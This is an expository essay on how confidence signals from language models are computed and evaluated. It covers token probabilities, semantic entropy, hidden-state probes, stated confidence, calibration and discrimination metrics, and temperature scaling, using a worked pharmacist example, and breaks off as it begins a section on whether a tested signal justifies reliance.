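# Whether uncertainty probes and confidence signals in neural networks justify reliance on their outputs

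## What the confidence signals are and how they are read out

A confidence signal is a number that accompanies a neural network's answer and is meant to show how likely that answer is to be correct. Most recent work on these signals concerns language models, the neural networks that generate text. The number may come from the probabilities a network computes while producing its answer, from a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity, or from the generated text itself, when the prompt asks for a statement of confidence.

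Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on. The model answers "KRAS G12C", a mutated form of the protein KRAS, and the interface shows "87% confident" beside it. She can use the answer or look the drug up. If looking it up takes c minutes and an undetected error would take L minutes to fix, checking saves time on average when 0.13 × L is greater than c. For a five-minute check and an error that would take an hour to fix, the expected loss from not checking is 0.13 × 60 = 7.8 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If the error would take only half an hour to fix, the expected loss is 3.9 minutes, less than the time needed to check. This calculation assumes that about 87% of answers labelled "87%" are correct, which the label alone does not establish.

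Reliance means acting on an output, or believing it, without checking it independently. The pharmacist may rely on a correct answer without being justified. If the interface had drawn the 87 from a random number generator, she would have ended up with the same true belief, but the number would have given her no reason to hold it. She may also rely reasonably on a signal with an excellent record and meet one of the 13 cases in 100 where the answer is wrong. People who agree about a signal's record can still disagree about whether that record is enough to justify her reliance.

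Before any of that, there is the plainer matter of what the 87 is. Several quite different calculations could have produced it.

### From the input to a probability

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The list at one layer and one position is a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the network computes a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

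pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as a sequence from training data to hidden states to probabilities to output, and sorts existing methods by the stage they read. It offers the sequence as a way to organise the analysis and does not claim to have verified it as a causal chain.

Suppose a model has written "KRAS G12" and only three continuations matter, C, D and V, with invented logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax exponentiates the logits, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each by their sum, 11.21, to give probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also sum to 1 whether or not any of the continuations is correct. So 0.66 is C's share among the available continuations. It is also the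 chance that C is correct only if training has made the model's probabilities match how often its continuations are correct.

Entropy summarises how widely the probabilities spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here the three terms are about 0.27, 0.34 and 0.23, and the total is about 0.85 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10 for three options, when all are equally likely. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), a paper on numerical prediction with language models, includes a confidence score calculated by dividing the average entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. For this single step, that formula gives 0.23, while the highest softmax probability from the same three logits is 0.66. Either number could be displayed as "confidence".

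### Scoring a whole answer

An answer usually has more than one token. The network assigns each token a probability given all the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities. If "KRAS" has probability 0.90, "G12" 0.95 and "C" 0.66, the sequence has probability of about 0.56.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so a long correct sentence can score below a short wrong one. A common remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For the three tokens above, this gives a typical token probability of 0.83. If the model instead writes a full sentence, adding five tokens at 0.99 each, the product falls slightly to 0.54, while the normalised score rises to 0.93. The extra tokens raise the average even though the claim about the drug is the same and the token that determines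 its meaning still has a probability of 0.66.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that length normalisation has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. In effect, it assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) instead averages the entropy at each step over the tokens of the answer, which takes into account the alternatives the model did not choose. Here too, a single doubtful token in a long, fluent sentence barely moves the mean.

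A bigger problem than length is that a sequence probability applies to one particular string of words, while the same claim can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". A model might divide its probability between the two sentences, and each would then get a low score even though only the wording is uncertain. The score measures how likely the model was to produce that wording, but a user wants to know about the claim.

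### Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed replacing the entropy over wordings with semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings. The model answers the same question several times, choosing randomly among likely tokens. The method then groups the answers by meaning, treating two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives a probability for each meaning, from which the entropy is calculated.

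Their example is a question about the capital of France. If the sampled answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each has a different meaning, so the entropy over wordings and the semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the first two mean the same thing. They form one group with probability 0.9, which lowers the semantic entropy to 0.33.

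Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version called discrete semantic entropy, which uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. In one of their examples, a language model given identical instructions sometimes named sotorasib's target as KRAS G12C and sometimes, wrongly, as G12D. If six of ten samples gave G12C and four gave G12D, the discrete semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The pharmacist who saw only one confident sentence would not have known that the answers varied.

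The grouping step adds its own errors because another model must judge entailment. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where samples dated a television service's launch as either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The judge put these in separate groups, which raised the score even though the answers did not conflict.

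Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with plain entropy across 30 combinations of tasks and models, mostly from the Llama 2 generation, and found that semantic entropy was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. When a correct answer was randomly paired with an incorrect one, semantic entropy gave the correct answer the better score 79% of the time, compared with 69% for plain entropy. Two years later, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three kinds of signal in five small Qwen2.5 models. Agreement among sampled answers was again the best at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

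Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, though, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. A model whose training text repeated a mistake will repeat it in all ten samples, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not help in such cases. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, as when a question has several good answers. Researchers call variation that comes from the question or the data aleatoric uncertainty, and variation that comes from what the model failed to learn epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model one assumes. Among the methods in their survey, the standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately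 and see where they disagree. For large language models this often takes too much computation, as Kuhn and colleagues note, and repeated sampling from a single model is the more practical substitute. Even sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) makes this objection to semantic methods in general and argues for going back to token probabilities.

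### Building a probe

A probe leaves the output aside and starts from a hidden state. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, give a clear version of the recipe. They put questions with known answers to a model, compare each reply with the reference answer, and label the question 1 if the reply was right and 0 if it was wrong. They also record the hidden state at the end of every layer. For each layer they then fit a logistic regression:

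p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting means searching for the w and b that make p high on the questions labelled 1 and low on the others, without changing the language model. For example, if a toy hidden state has three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a constant of −0.2, the weighted sum is 2.1. Adding the constant gives 1.9, and the sigmoid of 1.9 is 0.87, which an interface could display as "87% confident".

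Real hidden states are much longer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 2,560 numbers per state and 444 programming tasks, so the probe has far more weights than examples. A linear classifier of that size can generally fit the training labels perfectly even if the labels are random, so high accuracy on the training questions is not evidence that the probe has found a real signal. Researchers limit overfitting by penalizing large weights, and they test the probe on questions it has not seen.

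The same caution applies to the choice of layer. Cohen and colleagues found that the middle layers usually did best. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, average accuracy peaked at layer 17. Their main tabulated results use the best layer for each model and dataset, so someone who must choose a layer beforehand should expect somewhat worse results. The sound procedure is to fit the probe on one set of questions, choose the layer, token position and penalty on a second, and report the result on a third. Ghosh and colleagues divided 500 questions per condition in this way, 60/20/20. The choice can still be unreliable when usable data run short. In one of their conditions, with only 16 questions in the second set and 12 in the third, a probe scored 0.71 on the second and 0.33 on the third, where 0.5 is guessing, and they advise treating this result as noise.

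Examples from the same question all have to go into the same set, or the probe can do well by recognising the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) both group their data by question to prevent this.

The meaning of a probe's output depends entirely on its training labels. Wong and colleagues trained theirs to predict which option in a multiple-choice question the model would select, and the probes of Ghosh and colleagues predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree. An output of 87% from either probe would not by itself estimate the probability that the answer is right.

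Probes also differ in the position in the text at which they read. A probe on the last token of the prompt works before the model has generated anything. Ghosh and colleagues read there, after fixing an earlier version of their software that had let generated tokens leak into the recordings. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* also reads at this point, to predict whether the program the model is about to write will pass its tests. An early reading takes little compute and lets a system decline a question or pass it to a person before generating an answer. But it estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly, so it cannot distinguish one answer from another. If the model would give the correct answer, G12C, in six samples out of ten and G12D in the other four, a probe on the prompt gives the same number for all ten, at best about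 0.6.

A probe that reads after the answer can, in principle, give G12C a high score and G12D a low one, but it is hard to choose where to read. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the state at the last token often carries noise from repetition or off-topic text. Earlier work had found that the tokens stating the answer work better, but locating them requires matching the output against a reference answer, which an ordinary user does not have. The 2026 paper instead uses the last token of the first sentence. When a model writes out long reasoning, there are many possible positions between the first sentence and the last token. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a probe that reads at the end of successive paragraphs of a mathematical solution, and its predictions improve as the paragraphs approach the next intermediate answer.

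### Verbalised confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence signal is to ask the model how confident it is. *From Critic to Confidence* distinguishes a one-stage form, in which the model gives its answer and its confidence in a single response, from a two-stage form, in which a second prompt asks for the confidence afterwards. The model may state its confidence as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly confident".

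Verbalised confidence is part of the model's output, whereas the token probabilities and probe scores described above are measurements of the network's computation. A model that states "87%" generates those digits through the same softmax as any other text, and the digit probabilities might well favour round or frequent figures. The stated figure need not match the probabilities behind the answer. A hybrid method called P(True) prompts the model to say whether a proposed answer is true and uses the softmax probability of the affirmative reply as the confidence signal.

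Stated confidence is text, so it shifts with the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three measured the same underlying quantity, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The rank correlations between them, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Out of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may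 be more consistent, but the experiment shows that a stated percentage need not correspond to any stable quantity.

Companies tune most chat models on human ratings after initial training, which can make token probabilities match accuracy less closely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that for such models, the confidence a model states when asked can match accuracy better than the raw token probabilities do. It adds that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

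### Who can obtain which signal

| Signal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Answer probability, token entropy | Log probabilities of the generated tokens; for entropy, those of the alternatives too |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a model to compare them; log probabilities optional |
| P(True) | The log probability of the affirmative reply |
| Probe | Hidden states, and a stock of graded answers to train on |
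| Verbalised confidence | The text of the reply |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read all of these signals. With commercial models, access varies by model and changes over time. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that support for request parameters can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. They also report that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some log probabilities, but that several models failed when a request asked for two or more alternative tokens. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the log-probability field as "Ignored". A user's post titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and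 3.6 Flash return no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. The forum posts describe users' tests, not company policy.

Even a working interface may return only the few most likely tokens at each step. *From Critic to Confidence* computes its entropy from the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, so it leaves out the probability of all other tokens.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) explains that many estimators do not apply to closed models because token probabilities are unavailable, and lists generality among the advantages of verbalised confidence. Discrete semantic entropy also works from text alone, but it requires repeated queries. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, developed a second model that predicts confidence from the question and the generated answer, without access to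 the first model's internals. A probe needs that access, so the pharmacist's 87% can be a probe score only if the company that runs the model also runs the probe. Unless the company discloses how it produced the figure, she cannot tell whether it is a probe score or text the model was prompted to write.

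## How a signal is checked against correct and incorrect answers

Researchers test all of these signals in much the same way. They grade each answer against the ground truth, the independently established correct answer, and record a pair (pᵢ, yᵢ), where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Several measures summarise these pairs, and they can rank two signals differently.

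If seven of ten graded answers are right, a signal that gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 matches the overall success rate but does not distinguish one answer from another. A second signal that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one separates them perfectly, but 0.95 is badly misleading for answers that are all wrong.

### Calibration

A signal is calibrated if its figures match frequencies, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

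P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates calibration with a system that looks for disease in eye scans. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease show disease. The exact figure matters because a doctor would treat a 0.1% chance differently from a 30% chance, even though the system would classify both eyes as probably healthy.

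No finite test can check the condition at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers nₘ in each bin m:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

All of signal A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Signal B's ECE depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, 0.95 and 0.99 both fall into the top bin, which has an average confidence of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.278. With twenty bins, the two values fall into separate bins, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292.

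The number of bins also affects ECE on real data. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions and got 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. Someone comparing ECE values from two papers should first check that both used the same bins.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Signal B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 21, so its AUROC is 1. Signal A gives both answers the same confidence in all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

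The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve shows where the number comes from. For a threshold t, one calculates two shares:

true positive rate(t) = share of right answers with p ≥ t

false positive rate(t) = share of wrong answers with p ≥ t

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold t gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. At a threshold of 0.97, signal B has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, which is the best possible point. Signal A accepts either every answer or none, whatever the threshold.

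AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, since the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make classification decisions, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the wrong one scores higher one time in five, ignoring ties.

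Signals like A occur in practice. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) proposes a method for deriving factual confidence from a model's likelihoods. The method had the lowest ECE at every model size tested, but the paper warns that AUROC may be close to chance even when ECE is low. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), GPT-5-nano stated almost the same confidence for every item.

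### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For signal A this is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. For signal B it is (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10, or about 0.27. So B does worse, even though it separates the answers perfectly. Grouping the answers by confidence value k, with accuracy aₖ in each group and a overall, shows why:

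Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is a penalty for miscalibration, the second is a credit for separating answers into groups with different accuracy, and the third depends only on how often the model is right. Signal A has no penalty and no credit, so only the third term, 0.21, remains. Signal B has the largest possible credit, 0.21, but also a penalty of 0.27.

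| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.28 or 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |

### Which signal helps which user

Suppose the pharmacist gets these ten answers. As before, a check takes five minutes and always finds an error, while an undetected error loses her an hour. With signal A, the expected loss from leaving an answer unchecked is 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes, so she checks all ten, which takes 50 minutes. If she takes signal B at face value, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes for each answer at 0.99 and 3 minutes for each at 0.95, so she checks none and loses three hours to the three errors.

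But if she has seen signal B's graded record, she knows the answers at 0.95 are the bad ones. She checks those three, which takes 15 minutes. B is the better signal for a user who can set a threshold from past results, but it is dangerous for one who reads the percentage literally. A suits someone who needs only the overall rate, such as a hospital manager deciding whether staff may use the tool without checking its answers.

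Setting a threshold and withholding the answers below it is called selective prediction. It trades errors against coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer:

coverage(t) = number of answers with p ≥ t / n

error rate(t) = number of wrong answers with p ≥ t / number of answers with p ≥ t

Signal B has no errors at 70% coverage. Including one more answer raises the error rate to 12.5%, and including all ten raises it to 30%. With signal A, withholding answers means picking them at random, so the expected error rate stays at 30% however many are withheld.

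*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this trade-off on trivia questions, using the length-normalised log-probability of each answer as the signal. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gemma's accuracy rose less but still ended higher because it started higher. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, so the error rate at the intended coverage is more useful to its operator.

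### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and correcting this takes little computation. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that LeNet, a small, older image classifier, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that this happens because training can still reduce the loss by making a large network more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

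Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the sotorasib example, T = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The usual way to choose T is to leave the network unchanged, take a fresh set of graded examples, and find the value that gives the correct answers the highest total log-probability.

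In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling back to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958. They also show that the method does not need the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results has the same effect. The method can fail when the calibration set is small, because the model may make no mistakes on it. The best-fitting temperature is then 0, which sets every confidence to 100%.

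Tuning after initial training is one cause of poor calibration in language models, and Mattei and Loureiro name step-by-step reasoning as another. The correction can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 80%.

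Rescaling can repair calibration because calibration depends on the values of the scores. It does not change AUROC, which depends only on their order, because an increasing function preserves that order. Rescaling cannot help signal A because its ten equal scores remain equal under any function. If these ten answers were typical, replacing signal B's scores of 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0 would make all three measures perfect.

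Temperature scaling cannot make that replacement, because it can move a two-way probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The wrong answers therefore stay above 0.5. The best-fitting temperature for signal B is about 3.2, which gives 0.80 to the right answers and 0.71 to the wrong ones. The Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.18, but the ECE rises to 0.35 because the right answers are further from their accuracy of 100%. Platt scaling, a two-parameter version, also adds a constant to the logit, so it can move the wrong answers below 0.5.

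*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied different temperatures to the saved yes-or-no logits of two language models. Higher temperatures reduced both the ECE and the Brier score for Gemma-31B, while AUROC barely changed for either model. The wrong answers stayed wrong, since dividing two logits by the same positive number does not change which one is larger.

With three or more options, temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve only the order of the options within each question. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 for one question, and 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0 for another. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.62 to 0.47 in the first question and from 0.60 to 0.55 in the second, so the second question now has the higher top probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes AUROC as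 invariant to temperature scaling, but it uses four-option questions, so this claim is only approximately true.

A larger exception arises when the temperature is applied before the signal is computed. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) tuned one temperature for the token probabilities and then grouped answers by meaning, which improved both discrimination and calibration. The temperature changes how much probability each meaning receives, rather than only rescaling finished scores. The temperature setting that users adjust to make a chatbot's text more or less varied is not a calibration tool because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, it can change the answer itself and therefore whether the answer is right.

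### Separating monitoring from skill

AUROC has a drawback for anyone who wants to know how well a model monitors its own answers: it tends to rise when the model gets better at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, offers a correction. Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats the evidence on each trial as a number drawn from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of sentence. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′:

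d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of positive sentences that the model classifies as positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it classifies as positive, and z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ is about 2.

The evidence that decides the answer also limits the confidence. The further a number is from the middle, the more confidence it supports. For an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence and has no bias towards either answer, confidence has an AUROC of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. The difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the task, because the observer's monitoring is perfect in both cases.

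Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, so the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with weaker evidence. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence available for the decision.

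In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each model and task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, and it sometimes disagreed with the M-ratio. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when telling spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had when judging sentiment. They also note that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is fully independent of task skill, and that the method relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory.

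The M-ratio helps a developer decide whether to improve the model's monitoring or its knowledge. It is less useful to the pharmacist, who needs to know which answers to check. AUROC and the error rate at a given coverage directly measure how well the signal identifies those answers, whether a good result comes from the model's knowledge or its monitoring.

Many questions people ask language models, such as "What does sotorasib act on?", have no pair of alternatives from which to calculate H and F. Cacioli dropped meta-d′ from a study of 224,000 trivia answers for this reason. Some researchers use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives instead, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and their ratio stays near 1 however good or bad the monitoring is. When Cacioli calculated M-ratios this way, they mostly reflected whether confidence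 varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

Cacioli's replacement needs no such decision:

normalised metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the grades, which measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the signal is seen. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the signal reduces that uncertainty. Signal A would score 0 and signal B would score 1. The four models in the study, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. The new measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC, so in this sample it mainly changed how the results are interpreted.

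### When the grades are wrong

All these calculations assume that the answers are graded correctly. For open-ended questions, the grader is usually a program. The original program in Cacioli's study looked for an exact or near match with an accepted answer. When Cacioli compared its grades with 1,200 human judgements, the program had missed 53% of the answers that humans marked correct for one model and 26% for another. It failed on replies that contained the right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer replies than others.

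A new rule, which accepts a reply if it contains an accepted answer word for word, raised agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. Measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and Mistral-7B fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. After the correction, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. In a further check, 18.4% of the replies that the new rule still rejected were correct.

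A single grading error can noticeably change the result of a small test. If a grader marks one of signal B's seven right answers as wrong, its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.875, although the signal has not changed. Grading errors can also affect what a probe learns, because it is trained on the grades. If the grading program tends to reject long answers, the probe can learn to predict length and still score well on a test graded by the same program.

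### What the confidence scale does to stated confidence

Verbalised confidence also depends on the scale in the prompt. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those cases.

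When Dai and Wang changed the scale, a range of 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than 0 to 100 for every model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A range of 60 to 100 gave worse results. The models kept giving numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. Rounding persisted even on unusual ranges. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies.

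These counts clearly show the clustering on a few round numbers, but the advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is less certain. The M-ratios treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, a construction Cacioli rejects. The improvement in calibration depends heavily on how the answers are binned. When the scale changed, GPT-5.2's ECE on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

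A signal with few distinct values also gives its user few thresholds to choose from. If a model assigns a confidence of 100 to two thirds of its answers, no threshold can separate those answers, and anyone who wants to check only the least confident half must pick some of them at random.

### What a sound test of a probe needs

Researchers need to test a probe on questions that they did not use to train it, and the same rule applies to any temperature or threshold that they fit afterwards. *Truth in Contrast* scaled its scores to between 0 and 1 using the whole dataset, including the test items, then repeated the analysis with a separate set to confirm that its conclusions held.

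The text that the probe reads needs the same care. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a test meant to read a small model's hidden states before it answered logic problems. A later audit found that 56% of the gradable replies had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe might have been checking an existing answer instead of predicting a future one. A repeat of the test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and kept only replies that had not yet stated an answer.

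The next step is to compare the probe with simple baselines that don't require access to hidden states. Answers are more often wrong when they are long, when their tokens have low probability, or when the question is hard. In the repeated test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence only 0.515, but that baseline did not include difficulty. On a second set of questions, a baseline with token confidence and simple facts about each question, such as the number of reasoning steps it required, reached 0.681, against 0.683 for the probe. Other studies have found similarly small margins. The important measure is how much the probe adds to such a baseline, which the method of combining them can obscure. An early version of the combined probe compressed thousands of hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight.

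Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. If a model answers a question several times and is right only sometimes, one can measure how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong one. On the second set, it did so in 74% of 73 pairs. The probe had therefore picked up something besides difficulty, although a simple classifier that read only the visible words did equally well. Both comparisons matter in practice because difficulty can help a system choose which questions to pass to a person, but not which of several answers to give.

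An overall score can hide subjects in which the signal is less informative. In Cacioli's trivia data, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Gemma-2's confidence scored 0.08 in that category, which would include a pharmacist's questions, about half its overall score. A test should therefore cover the subjects in which people will use the signal.

Finally, every figure needs a confidence interval. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample from the test data at random with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. It should draw whole questions, with all their answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. The width of the interval often depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total number of answers. In an early test with only about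 19 wrong answers, the estimated gain in AUROC from adding hidden states was 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.290.

Calibration needs large samples too. Seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 89%, so signal A's calibration error of 0 is weak evidence that it is calibrated. If the pharmacist's supplier had graded 100 independent answers labelled "87%" and found 87 right, the margin of error would still be about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, it would be about 2.

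## The view that a tested signal is enough

Suppose the pharmacist's supplier has graded thousands of answers of the kind she asks for, and those labelled "95%" were right about 95 times in 100. On one view, this gives her all the justification she needs to rely on the next answer with that label, whether or not the network understands pharmacology.

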